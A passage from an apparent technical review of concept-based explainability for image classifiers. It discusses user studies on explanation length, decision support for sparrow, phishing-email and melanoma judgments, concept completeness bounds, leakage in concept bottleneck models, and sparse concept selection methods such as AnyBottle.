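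Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, train a model so that its concept scores depend on the right part of the picture. Each concept score is the average of a grid of local scores. For training pictures in which people have marked the relevant region, the model learns to give high local scores inside the region and low ones outside. It is also trained so that blurring the region lowers the concept score more than blurring another part of similar size. After training, the model needs only the picture, with no region marked.

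On six datasets, this model's strongest evidence fell in the right place more often than that of 12 other concept models. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. It still beat them all when only 5% of the training pictures had concept labels and marked regions. This makes it a promising way to keep belly scores from depending on the head. But a score for "yellow belly" could still respond to the wrong property of the belly, such as its stripes.

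### A test that would settle the matter

The most informative next step would be to apply the oracle rule to real photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues did not do this for CUB, whose labels make it difficult. The rule works only if the true concepts determine the class, but the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the annotators' labels for each photograph identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly.

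Researchers could avoid this problem by defining the classes themselves. One class might be "yellow belly and striped wings" and another "yellow belly and plain wings", regardless of species. Experts would label what is visible in each photograph and leave out any where the belly or wings are hidden. The researchers would then train several concept models, freeze their scores, and compare a trained classifier with the oracle rule. They should include random mixtures with invented names as a control. The trained classifier should do well with these, while the oracle rule should do no better than chance.

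The photographs would also need unusual combinations of features. If every bird with a yellow belly also has a black crown, a "yellow belly" score that responds only to black crowns will pass the test. Males, females and young birds of the same species often differ in colour, so photographs of them could supply some of these combinations without an image generator. If the oracle rule then did almost as well as the trained classifier for concepts labelled by CLIP, the failures on Elements would probably be due to its artificial pictures. A large gap between the two would mean that the names are unreliable on ordinary photographs too.

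## How many concepts can people use, and do they help?

Even accurate concept scores are useful only if people can take in the explanation and make better decisions with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people take in explanations of different lengths, using 125 crowdworkers, who generally knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example photographs for each label instead. The 32-concept group had 50 people and the others had 25 each.

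For the concept groups, the task worked like this:

1. The participant looked at a photograph of a scene and a list of concepts, and ticked every concept they could see.
2. The screen showed a weighted sum of the concepts for each of four scenes, identified only by letters. The sums changed as the participant ticked concepts.
3. The participant guessed which of the four scenes the model had predicted.

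Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct ticks would give the model's scene the highest sum.

| Explanation | Visible concepts ticked | Median time per photograph | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

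Random guessing would identify the prediction 25% of the time. For the concept groups, the last column gives how often the participants' ticks produced the highest sum for the right scene, so it doesn't use their guesses. The concept groups did slightly better than the group with examples, but individual results varied so much (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points) that the difference could easily be due to chance.

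People with longer lists took more time in total but less per concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. They may have missed more concepts partly because they hurried.

### Is 32 the limit?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants how many concepts they would prefer. A chart showed them that explanations with more concepts matched the model's predictions more often. Of the participants, 12% chose 4 concepts, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64.

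They conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. The results support keeping explanations short, but they don't establish 32 as the limit. No group worked with more than 32 concepts, so the study could not show that performance gets worse beyond that number. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. People's ability to identify the model's prediction hardly changed, possibly because a longer sum can still favour the right scene when a person misses a few concepts.

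The participants' preferences support a limit of 16 concepts at least as well as a limit of 32, because 73% chose 16 or fewer. Their choices also depended on the chart. If 64 concepts had matched the model far more often than 32, more people would probably have chosen 64.

The clearest drawback of extra concepts is the time they take. Participants in the 32-concept group saw only five photographs instead of ten, because the full set had made the study "too long and overwhelming". But these participants had to tick the concepts themselves, which is harder than reading an explanation in which the model has already marked them.

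Any such limit applies to the number of concepts in a single explanation, not to the number in the whole vocabulary. Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their limit with methods that use hundreds or thousands of concepts, but those numbers are vocabulary sizes, and a model with a large vocabulary can still use just a few concepts in each explanation.

### New concepts take longer than extra lines

The number of items is not the only thing that can make an explanation hard to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested several other factors using rules about imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Some rules were for recommending food and others for recommending medicine. For example, a grumpy alien in rainy weather might want dairy products or vegetables. Participants chose a recommendation,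 checked one, or decided whether a changed circumstance would affect the answer.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 crowdworkers and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing practice questions. They measured how much longer participants took to answer correctly when given a more complex explanation.

| Addition to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
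| One more item in each rule's recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| One more concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

A concept here was a combination of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", that appeared in several rules. Each extra concept added about as much time as five or six extra rules. The effect of repeating conditions was too small to distinguish from chance.

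None of these additions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe this led people to take longer rather than make more mistakes. The same behavior may explain why accuracy stayed steady in the study with 8, 16 and 32 concepts.

Some explanations defined a name for each concept on a separate line and used that name in the rules. Others had no names, and their rules spelled out the combination that the name stood for every time. The names slowed people down by about 8 seconds for food and 13 seconds for medicine. This is surprising because grouping usually helps memory. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. But most people already know those abbreviations, whereas participants had to look up what the new names meant.

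This result is therefore a reason for caution about concepts that readers have to learn, such as the invented words that Hewitt and colleagues propose. It applies less to concepts like "red plumage", which birdwatchers already know. People may find ten familiar concepts easier to use than three new ones.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

The experiments above measured how well people can follow an explanation. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts help people make better decisions. After exclusions, 363 people in one study judged whether emails were legitimate or phishing attempts, and 342 people in another judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

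Each person judged ten items without learning whether their answers were correct. Bogani and colleagues chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. To limit mental effort, they used only six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails and "striped chest" and "white throat" for birds.

They randomly assigned participants to four kinds of support, but later filled places in particular groups of the sparrow study. People with interactive concepts could click a concept to switch it between present and absent, and the model then updated its label. The table shows how often participants were right.

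| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and interactive concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, but adding concepts to the label brought no significant overall gain. On emails the model got wrong, people with the fixed display judged 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This benefit would be valuable, since an explanation should help people notice mistakes. However, the interactive group saw the same concepts and had no significant advantage on these emails, so the result may not be reliable.

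For sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. This doesn't show that concepts are better than a label alone, and direct comparisons between the concept groups and the label-only group were not significant. With about 85 people per group, the study may have been too small to detect the difference. Even if everyone were equally skilled, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 79% and 83% would require roughly 150 people per group, judging ten birds each.

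The concept groups also had an advantage before they saw any explanation. Their instructions defined the six features, listed which species each one indicated, and included pictures showing where to look. Every group saw example photographs of both species, but the label-only group did not get these instructions. Some of the benefit of concepts may therefore have come from learning how to identify the birds.

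Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group without support and only 9 were in the interactive group. If the remaining people without support were unusually attentive, the study underestimates how much the model helped. Restricting the analysis to the first 400 recruits, whom Bogani and colleagues had assigned completely at random, did not change the results.

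### People who never clicked

In the sparrow study, 30 of the 86 people who could change the model's concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, and its advantage over the label-only group became just significant (p = 0.049). The researchers conclude that people need to interact with the model to get the full benefit.

Self-selection is the problem, because people who click may simply be more careful. Suppose two-thirds of every group are careful and right 85% of the time, while the others are right 70% of the time. Every group then averages 80%. If we exclude the careless people from only one group, its average rises to 85%, even though the support it received made no difference.

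The reported percentages suggest that something like this happened. Excluding 30 people raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, so those 30 must have averaged about 77%. They had seen the same information as the people with fixed concepts, who averaged 82%. With only 30 people, the difference could be chance, but we would expect it if the excluded people were less careful.

Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection probably can't explain the whole result, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement in the email study. But it did raise the odds of a correct answer about an email with interactive concepts from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds without support. For sparrows, the figure rose from 1.98 to 2.69. Self-selection could also have a larger effect in the sparrow study, because carefulness may matter more when people have to examine an unfamiliar bird.

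The results from Bogani and colleagues provide a better argument against self-selection. Participants were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. The difference remained when they considered only people who clicked at least once and allowed for differences between individuals, so careful people doing better overall would not explain it. But people still chose when to click, and may have done so for the photographs they examined most closely. For emails, changing a concept made no significant difference.

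Bogani and colleagues suggest that interaction helps when the task is difficult and the concepts are easy to recognise. When two of them labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows and 74% for emails. But the two studies differed in both task difficulty and how easy the concepts were to recognise, so we can't tell from them which matters.

Correcting the concepts could also help much more with sparrows than with emails. On the full test set, the model identified 81.4% of the sparrows from the concepts it detected, and all of them from the true concepts. For emails, the figures were 92.3% and 93%. Even perfect corrections would have raised accuracy on emails by only 0.7 percentage points, which may explain why clicking didn't help there.

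In both studies, people changed concepts mainly when the model had them wrong. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. Wrong concepts may also make an accurate model less useful when people can't change them. In an exploratory analysis, people with the fixed display seemed less likely to accept a correct label when more of its concepts were wrong. People who could change the concepts did not show this pattern.

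### What happens with dermatologists

Experts might benefit more, since they already know the concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, with help from a model that used 22 concepts and classified about 70% of these photographs correctly.

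All participants could see the concepts and change them with sliders, and one group also had saliency maps. That group was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the other group, but the difference was not significant. Since nobody worked without concepts, the study can't show whether concepts helped.

When doctors changed concept values themselves in the study by Furby and colleagues, the values generally became more accurate. But unlike in the simulations by Koh and colleagues, the model's diagnoses did not improve and tended to get worse. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighs the concepts differently from the doctors. However, they classified only 48 of the 93 changes as corrections. In the other cases, the doctors seem to have been trying out values to see how the model would respond, which is a reasonable way to learn about a model but doesn't test whether corrections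 help.

They also ran a larger study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. With the more accurate of two models, people who saw concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people who saw only the advice. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined improvement was significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-tailed test, which can detect improvement but not harm. Each group had just 13 people. Changing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy, although people who changed them agreed with the model more often.

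Editing concepts may work better when the user is the authority on them. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender in which people could edit the concepts in their own profiles, and these edits improved the accuracy of the recommendations by 20% to 47%. People know their own interests best, whereas a doctor and a model can both be wrong about a lesion.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it explained its diagnosis in terms of concepts they use than when it gave only the diagnosis. Greater confidence isn't necessarily good, because people can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

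Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with only the system's diagnosis and then with an explanation that named the relevant features and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

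This is the best evidence so far that concept explanations help experts, but the dermatologists saw the same images in both phases. A second look alone might have improved their diagnoses. The explanations also combined named concepts with image regions, so the study can't show which helped.

### Testing the unit by itself

To find out whether the unit matters, an experiment would have to change only the unit. Everyone could judge the same sparrows with the same predicted labels, 80% of them correct. Different explanation methods may need different models, so the researchers would choose photographs on which all the models give the same label. They would then randomly assign people to see one of the following:

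- the label alone
- the label and five named concepts
- the label and five image regions
- the label and five matches with prototypes
- the label and five true but irrelevant statements about the photograph

The irrelevant statements would show how much people gain just from spending longer on each picture. Everyone would read the same field guide beforehand, so only the explanations could give the concept group an advantage.

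To deal with self-selection, the researchers could randomly require half the people in each group that gets an explanation to check every item before answering. Who engages with the explanation would then depend on chance. The analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, even people who ignore the instructions.

An evaluation should also report people's accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect labels. With 80% of the labels correct, an explanation that persuaded people to accept every label would raise their accuracy from the 73% they achieved without support to 80%, but they would miss all of the model's mistakes.

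Additional groups could see 10, 20, 40 or 80 concepts, all familiar and already marked by the model. Comparing these groups would be a more reliable way to find the length beyond which explanations stop helping, if there is one, than asking people which length they prefer. The researchers should repeat the experiment with doctors and medical images, because doctors who use the terms every day may be able to handle explanations that overwhelm crowdworkers.

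## What a small set of concepts leaves out

People need short explanations, but a model restricted to a few concepts may lose information it needs to predict accurately. Seven yes-or-no concepts allow only 2⁷ = 128 combinations of answers, so a model needs at least eight to give each of 200 bird species its own combination. In practice it needs many more, because real attributes don't divide the species so evenly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a bottleneck model that was trained on 22 of the usual 112 CUB attributes and identified only 47.61% of the birds correctly.

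Showing only the concepts that contribute most to each prediction avoids part of this conflict. But the reader then doesn't see the other concepts, and someone still has to name and check every concept in the vocabulary.

### Can the concepts reproduce the prediction?

A set of concepts is complete if its scores retain enough information to reproduce the network's prediction. Kůr and colleagues take this idea from a 2020 paper by Yeh and colleagues, who rebuilt a network's activations from the concept scores, ran the original final layers on them, and measured how often the resulting labels were correct. Kůr and colleagues instead measure how well the scores recover the network's own outputs, whether right or wrong. The two measures can differ, for example, when a network calls a deer a ship because of a blue background. The concept "blue background" then helps to reproduce the network's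 output but not the correct label.

As before, a stands for a layer's activations and â for the version that the decoder rebuilds from the concept scores. If G stands for the remaining layers, the original class score is G(a) and the reconstructed one is G(â). Three errors matter, each a root mean square over many pictures:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between a and â.
- The fidelity error is the difference between G(a) and G(â).
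- The completeness error is the smallest difference from G(a) that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

Kůr and colleagues prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and then applying G is one function of the concept scores, and the best possible function of those scores does at least as well. The second holds because L is the highest rate at which G can amplify a change in the activations, so for every picture the difference between G(a) and G(â) is at most L times the distance between a and â. Squaring both sides, averaging over the pictures and taking the square root gives the second inequality.

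Suppose a layer has two neurons and the class score is 3a₁ + 4a₂. Then L is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table shows two possible errors in rebuilding the activations.

| Error, a − â | Length | Bound (5 × length) | Actual change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 |

Both errors have the same length and therefore the same bound, but the first doesn't affect the score, while the second changes it by the full 2.5. But if the second error is the same for every picture, a new final step could add 2.5 to every reconstructed score, and the completeness error would be zero.

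The concepts are therefore nearly complete whenever the bound is small, but they may still be adequate when it is large. Kůr and colleagues measured how loose the bound is on an ImageNet classifier, using 5, 25 or 50 concepts found by five different methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound for concepts taken from just before the final layer, and about a tenth for concepts from the last grid of activations, before the network averages over the picture. The rebuilding errors lay mostly in directions that hardly affect the final layer's output, and errors in different parts of the picture partly cancelled out.

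These ratios barely changed with the number of concepts. But they don't measure how large the errors were, so they are not evidence that five concepts are enough for ImageNet.

Kůr and colleagues also trained new final steps on the concept scores, in case the decoder had missed useful information. This reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. The concepts themselves therefore probably lack most of the information missing from the reconstructed predictions, although a better final step may exist.

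The contributions in an explanation may not add up to the prediction. If every step after the concept scores is linear, as in ICE, they add up exactly to the reconstructed score. Otherwise, their sum can depend on how we calculate them. Suppose a model multiplies two concept scores, both equal to 1, so its output is 1. Adding either concept to an empty picture leaves the output at 0, so contributions measured this way sum to 0. Removing either concept from the full picture lowers the output by 1, so contributions measured by removal sum to 2.

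None of this concerns what the concepts mean. Schmalwasser and colleagues used random mixtures to show that a set of concepts can be complete even if the concepts in it are meaningless.

### When a score carries more than its name

If the named concepts are incomplete, training can still improve the model's accuracy by storing the missing information in the scores of the concepts it does have. This is leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally common species, and its "black wing" score behaves like this:

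| Species | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| American crow | 1 | 0.99 |
| Red-winged blackbird | 1 | 0.91 |
| Northern cardinal | 0 | 0.09 |
| Snowy egret | 0 | 0.01 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the model classifies every wing correctly, so its concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact score also identifies the species.

We can measure the extra information in bits using mutual information, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another on average. Learning the true value of "black wing" narrows four equally likely species down to two, which is 1 bit. Learning the score narrows them down to one, which is 2 bits. A score leaks information about the label when it has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does, as in this example.

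Leakage between concepts means that a concept's score gives more information about another concept than its true value would. If the blackbird is the only one of the four birds with a red shoulder patch, a reader can infer from a "black wing" score of 0.91 that the shoulder is red. The true value of 1 isn't enough to infer this, because the crow also has black wings.

A linear classifier can easily use the small difference between 0.91 and 0.99. Suppose the score for "crow" is 100 times the "black wing" score minus 95, and the score for "blackbird" is always 0. The "crow" score is then 99 − 95 = 4 for the crow and 91 − 95 = −4 for the blackbird, so both birds are labeled correctly. If a birdwatcher confirms that the blackbird's wing is black and sets the concept to 1, its "crow" score rises to 5. The classifier then labels it a crow, even though the correction was accurate.

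The 0.91 could also reflect uncertainty, if the red patch makes it harder to detect that the wing is black. The extra information is leakage under the definition in either case.

### The case against leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends treatment for cancer patients using concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover. If the model stores signs of spread in its score for the tumour's appearance, a doctor who corrects that score may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to appearance.

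To measure leakage about the label, they calculate for each concept

(I(score; label) − I(true value; label)) / H(label)

and replace negative results with zero. Here I is mutual information and H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything. For the four birds, H(label) is 2 bits, so the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A similar formula compares pairs of concepts.

Two of their models show that leakage can be hard to detect. Both were bottleneck models for pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model's label accuracy stayed at 100%, while the other's fell to about 33%. The second model had been trained with one-tenth as much weight on concept accuracy as the first.

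Across eight test settings, the leakage measure correlated with the accuracy that models lost in this way. The correlation was 0.72 for CUB and 0.49 for skin lesions, and it reached 0.84 on artificial pictures. Leakage between concepts usually correlated more weakly with the lost accuracy.

Leakage tends to be worse with a small set of concepts. When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. Putting more weight on concept accuracy reduced leakage, but never to zero. They also found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when a linear final step had to learn a task that was not linear in the concepts. A linear step is easier to read, but it can hide the complexity in the concept scores.

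They advise first training a classifier on the true concept values. If even a complex classifier isn't accurate enough and no more concepts are available, they conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept model.

Almudévar and colleagues (2025), whose work Espinosa Zarlenga summarises, similarly argue that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee an effective bottleneck. If the bottleneck is ineffective, someone reading the concept scores cannot fully reconstruct how the model reached its prediction.

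### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete vocabularies are normal. Labelling concepts is expensive, nobody can list every useful concept in advance, and even vocabularies generated by language models usually leave a gap in accuracy. The advice above would rule out concept models for most real tasks.

The proposed alternative, "benign leakage", has two conditions. The extra information must cover what the named concepts lack, and the information about each named concept must be in the part of the model that a correction changes. A hybrid model can meet both by passing the classifier its named concept scores and a separate group of unnamed activations.

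Such a model also needs the right training, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for label errors made while every named concept is set to its true value. In these steps, the named scores contain only the true concepts, so the unnamed activations must supply whatever else the classifier needs. The classifier also learns to use corrected concept values.

The table compares a hybrid model trained this way with the independently trained model from the start of this section. Concept ranking measures how often a picture with a concept scores higher than one without it.

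| | Named concepts | Unnamed activations | Accuracy on birds | Concept ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 22 | 0 | 47.61% | 93.90% |
| Hybrid model with penalty | 22 | 500 | 73.31% | 93.65% |

Correcting concepts raised the hybrid model's accuracy further. Without the penalty, corrections had little effect on the same kind of model. The two sides therefore agree that leakage can ruin interventions, but the experiment shows that it doesn't always do so. Models whose extra information survives a correction gave similar results on four other tasks. But on animal pictures with only 9 of 85 concepts, a model that kept its extra information in the concept scores became less accurate as the researcher corrected them.

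The evidence that the hybrid model uses concepts the same way as an ordinary one is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent models with different random starting values shared 4.45, and a hybrid model without the penalty shared only 2.01 with the independent model. But 500 small weights can outweigh five large ones. If every activation is 1, five concepts with a weight of 2 contribute 10 in total, while 500 unnamed activations with a weight of 0.1 contribute 50. Reporting the share of each prediction that came from the unnamed activations would be more informative.

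Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that, with an incomplete vocabulary, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either, so it offers the same partial explanation with lower accuracy. This seems wrong for models with a readable final step, because without leakage the concept scores account for the whole prediction, even when it is incorrect. The hybrid model is right more often, but its named concepts account for only part of the result. A birdwatcher who wants to know the species would reasonably prefer the hybrid, while a hospital that has to rule out any influence of skin tone on a diagnosis would reasonably prefer the model without leakage.

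With a hybrid model, an explanation can include a line such as "unnamed evidence: 0.9", which shows how much the named concepts leave out. If the extra information is in the "black wing" score instead, the explanation wrongly presents it as evidence of a black wing.

The remaining dispute is largely about measurement. Espinosa Zarlenga treats successful corrections as evidence that a model uses its concepts properly. Parisini and colleagues regard failed corrections as proof of leakage, but don't think successful ones rule it out. One reason comes from concept embedding models, which have two lists of numbers for each concept, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. Training with corrections can make the correct list more informative about the label than the incorrect one. A correction may then improve the prediction because the chosen list contains clues to the label, and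 not because of the concept itself. They found this effect on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

Their own leakage formula cannot settle the question for these models, because estimates of mutual information depend on how many numbers represent a concept. Both sides also used stored labels as corrections, so we don't know how well people would correct a leaky but well-trained model.

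### Adding one concept at a time

Another response to the conflict is to use concepts more sparingly, usually with a sparse final layer. Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so a concept keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The label-free model of 2023, for example, was designed to have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. With 200 species and 30 weights each, the vocabulary could still contain up to 6,000 concepts.

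Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, build the vocabulary up from nothing. Their method works like this for pictures:

1. A small network, the teacher, learns to predict the label from the backbone's activations, without any concepts.
2. A sparse autoencoder supplies a pool of 8,192 unnamed candidates.
3. A linear model predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far. The remaining differences are the residual.
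4. In the pictures with the largest residuals, the program looks for patches that influence the teacher but not the current concept model. Candidates that are strongly active there go on a shortlist.
5. The program adds the candidate that best matches the residual and returns to step 3.

For a single label, the score in step 5 is

|c₁R₁ + … + cₙRₙ| / ‖c‖

where cᵢ is the candidate's activation in picture i, Rᵢ is the residual there, and ‖c‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Take four pictures and two invented candidates for the label "chainsaw":

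| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | |
| Toothed chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 / 1 = 2 |
| Shiny metal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 / 4.24 = 1.41 |

"Shiny metal" has stronger activations, but it is also active in a picture that needs no correction, so the search selects "toothed chain". If this is the first concept, refitting the linear model reduces the residual to (0, 0.67, −0.33, −0.33), and the search continues with that residual.

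Selection stops when the model's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or when adding more concepts no longer helps. An AI agent then names the chosen concepts by experimenting with them, which would be impractical for all 8,192 candidates.

The next table shows the results on six image datasets, alongside those of a version that added concepts at random. The gap is the concept model's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

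| Dataset | Selected concepts | Gap | Random concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 types of machine | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first five datasets, random selection was on average about as accurate as careful selection but needed more concepts each time, so the main benefit of AnyBottle there is a smaller vocabulary. Its concepts were also more consistent, meaning that the pictures or patches that activated each one most strongly were more alike. On skin lesions, by contrast, careful selection made a large difference to accuracy, but the model still needed 447 concepts for seven classes. Stammer and colleagues attribute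 this partly to a weak teacher.

On all datasets but one, AnyBottle used fewer concepts than four earlier models that need no human concept labels, including the label-free model and DN-CBM. Its accuracy gap to its teacher was as small as theirs or smaller, except on skin lesions, where DN-CBM did better with about ten times as many concepts. Each model had its own backbone and teacher, so the comparison shows how much accuracy each model lost by using concepts, not which model is the most accurate.

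The reduction was even larger on text. For news articles in four categories, AnyBottle reached 90.36% accuracy with about 94 concepts, while a linear classifier that used 31,477 dictionary entries reached 90.42%. For sentences from medical abstracts, AnyBottle reached 76.03% with 100 concepts, while a classifier that used 25,893 entries reached 73.58%.

The model can use so few concepts partly because it also uses how strongly each one activates. When Stammer and colleagues reduced every score to present or absent, the model selected more concepts on all six image datasets, for example 90 instead of 34 on Imagenette and 335 instead of 166 for flowers. Relying on graded scores may be harmless, since a flower can be more or less purple. But the strength of the "black wing" score also distinguished a crow from a blackbird, so a small set of concepts with graded scores can contain more information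 than the list of their names.

### Fewer concepts for easy pictures

AnyBottle also varies the length of its explanations. It keeps the concepts in the order it found them and trains the final classifier with nested dropout. At each training step, the program draws a random number l and sets every concept after the l-th to zero. With 34 concepts, the first is available in every step, the tenth in 25 of 34 on average, and the last in one of 34. The classifier therefore learns to make the best prediction it can from the first few concepts and to refine that prediction as others become available.

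For a new picture, the model can use concepts in this order and stop when its confidence is high enough. It needed two active concepts to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and three on one of a boxer dog. For a photograph of a polar bear, it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

On three of the datasets, the first 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy. The skin lesion dataset required 135, far more than the 32 concepts in the longest explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested on people, although many of the 135 may be inactive in any one picture.

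Stopping at 90% confidence doesn't mean the prediction is 90% likely to be correct, and the remaining concepts could still change the label. The concepts also come in the same order for every picture, so one that would settle a particular case immediately may come late in the list.

A small vocabulary is easier to check. Checking matters because AnyBottle selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a misleading background, a good selection will include it. Automatic names can also be wrong. One Imagenette concept was named "gas-station fuel nozzle" but was also active on what appear to be parts of chainsaws. A person could find such errors in a list of 34 concepts but would be unlikely to check thousands.

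### The smallest set that keeps the label

An explanation can also be short because it lists only what is needed to keep a prediction the same. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for two types of minimal set:

- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the label when all other named concepts are erased from the activations.
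- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the label.

In both cases, no smaller part of the set can be enough to have the same effect. Suppose a classifier recognises a cardinal if either its crest or its red wing is present. The two abductive explanations are "crest" and "red wing", because either is enough. The only contrastive explanation is the pair, because the label changes only if both are gone.

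Being certain that two concepts out of 300 are enough to determine the label would require testing every combination of the other 298, which is 2²⁹⁸ cases. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that adding a concept back never changes the label away from the original one. They then only need to erase all 298 together and run the final layers once. They report evidence for this assumption but don't prove that it always holds.

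The resulting explanations can be very short. "Forest" alone was enough for some pictures of deer, and "harbour" alone for some pictures of ships. Canizales and colleagues found that a few short explanations applied to a large majority of the pictures with the same outcome. These explanations are much easier to read than those Soria and colleagues produced for ProtoPNet, which needed an average of 314 similarities to meet a stricter guarantee.

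However, a short explanation is rarely the only one. One search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per picture for photographs of cars that a classifier labelled correctly, and an average of over 10,000 for satellite images of lakes that another classifier mistook for pasture. Someone who sees only the explanation "forest" has learned one way to preserve the label and may wrongly conclude that the rest of the picture played no part.

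The number of short explanations also depends on how the concepts are erased. For the same photographs of cars, a search limited to one or two concepts found an average of 216 abductive explanations with one erasure method and almost none with another.

A small example suggests a reason. Suppose a picture's activations are (3, 4, 5), where the first number stands for "forest", the second for "harbour", and the third for nothing in the vocabulary. The first method erases "harbour" by setting its number to zero, which gives (3, 0, 5). The second method starts by rebuilding the activations from the named concepts alone, which gives (3, 4, 0), and then erases "harbour", which gives (3, 0, 0). With the first method, "forest" may therefore be enough only in combination with the unnamed third number. The methods differ in other ways too, so this may not explain the whole difference.

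For two other classifiers, rebuilding the activations from a vocabulary of 200 concepts often changed the label before anything was erased, and Canizales and colleagues stopped using the second method on them. The vocabulary was incomplete for those classifiers, and a one- or two-concept explanation from the first method would not have revealed this.
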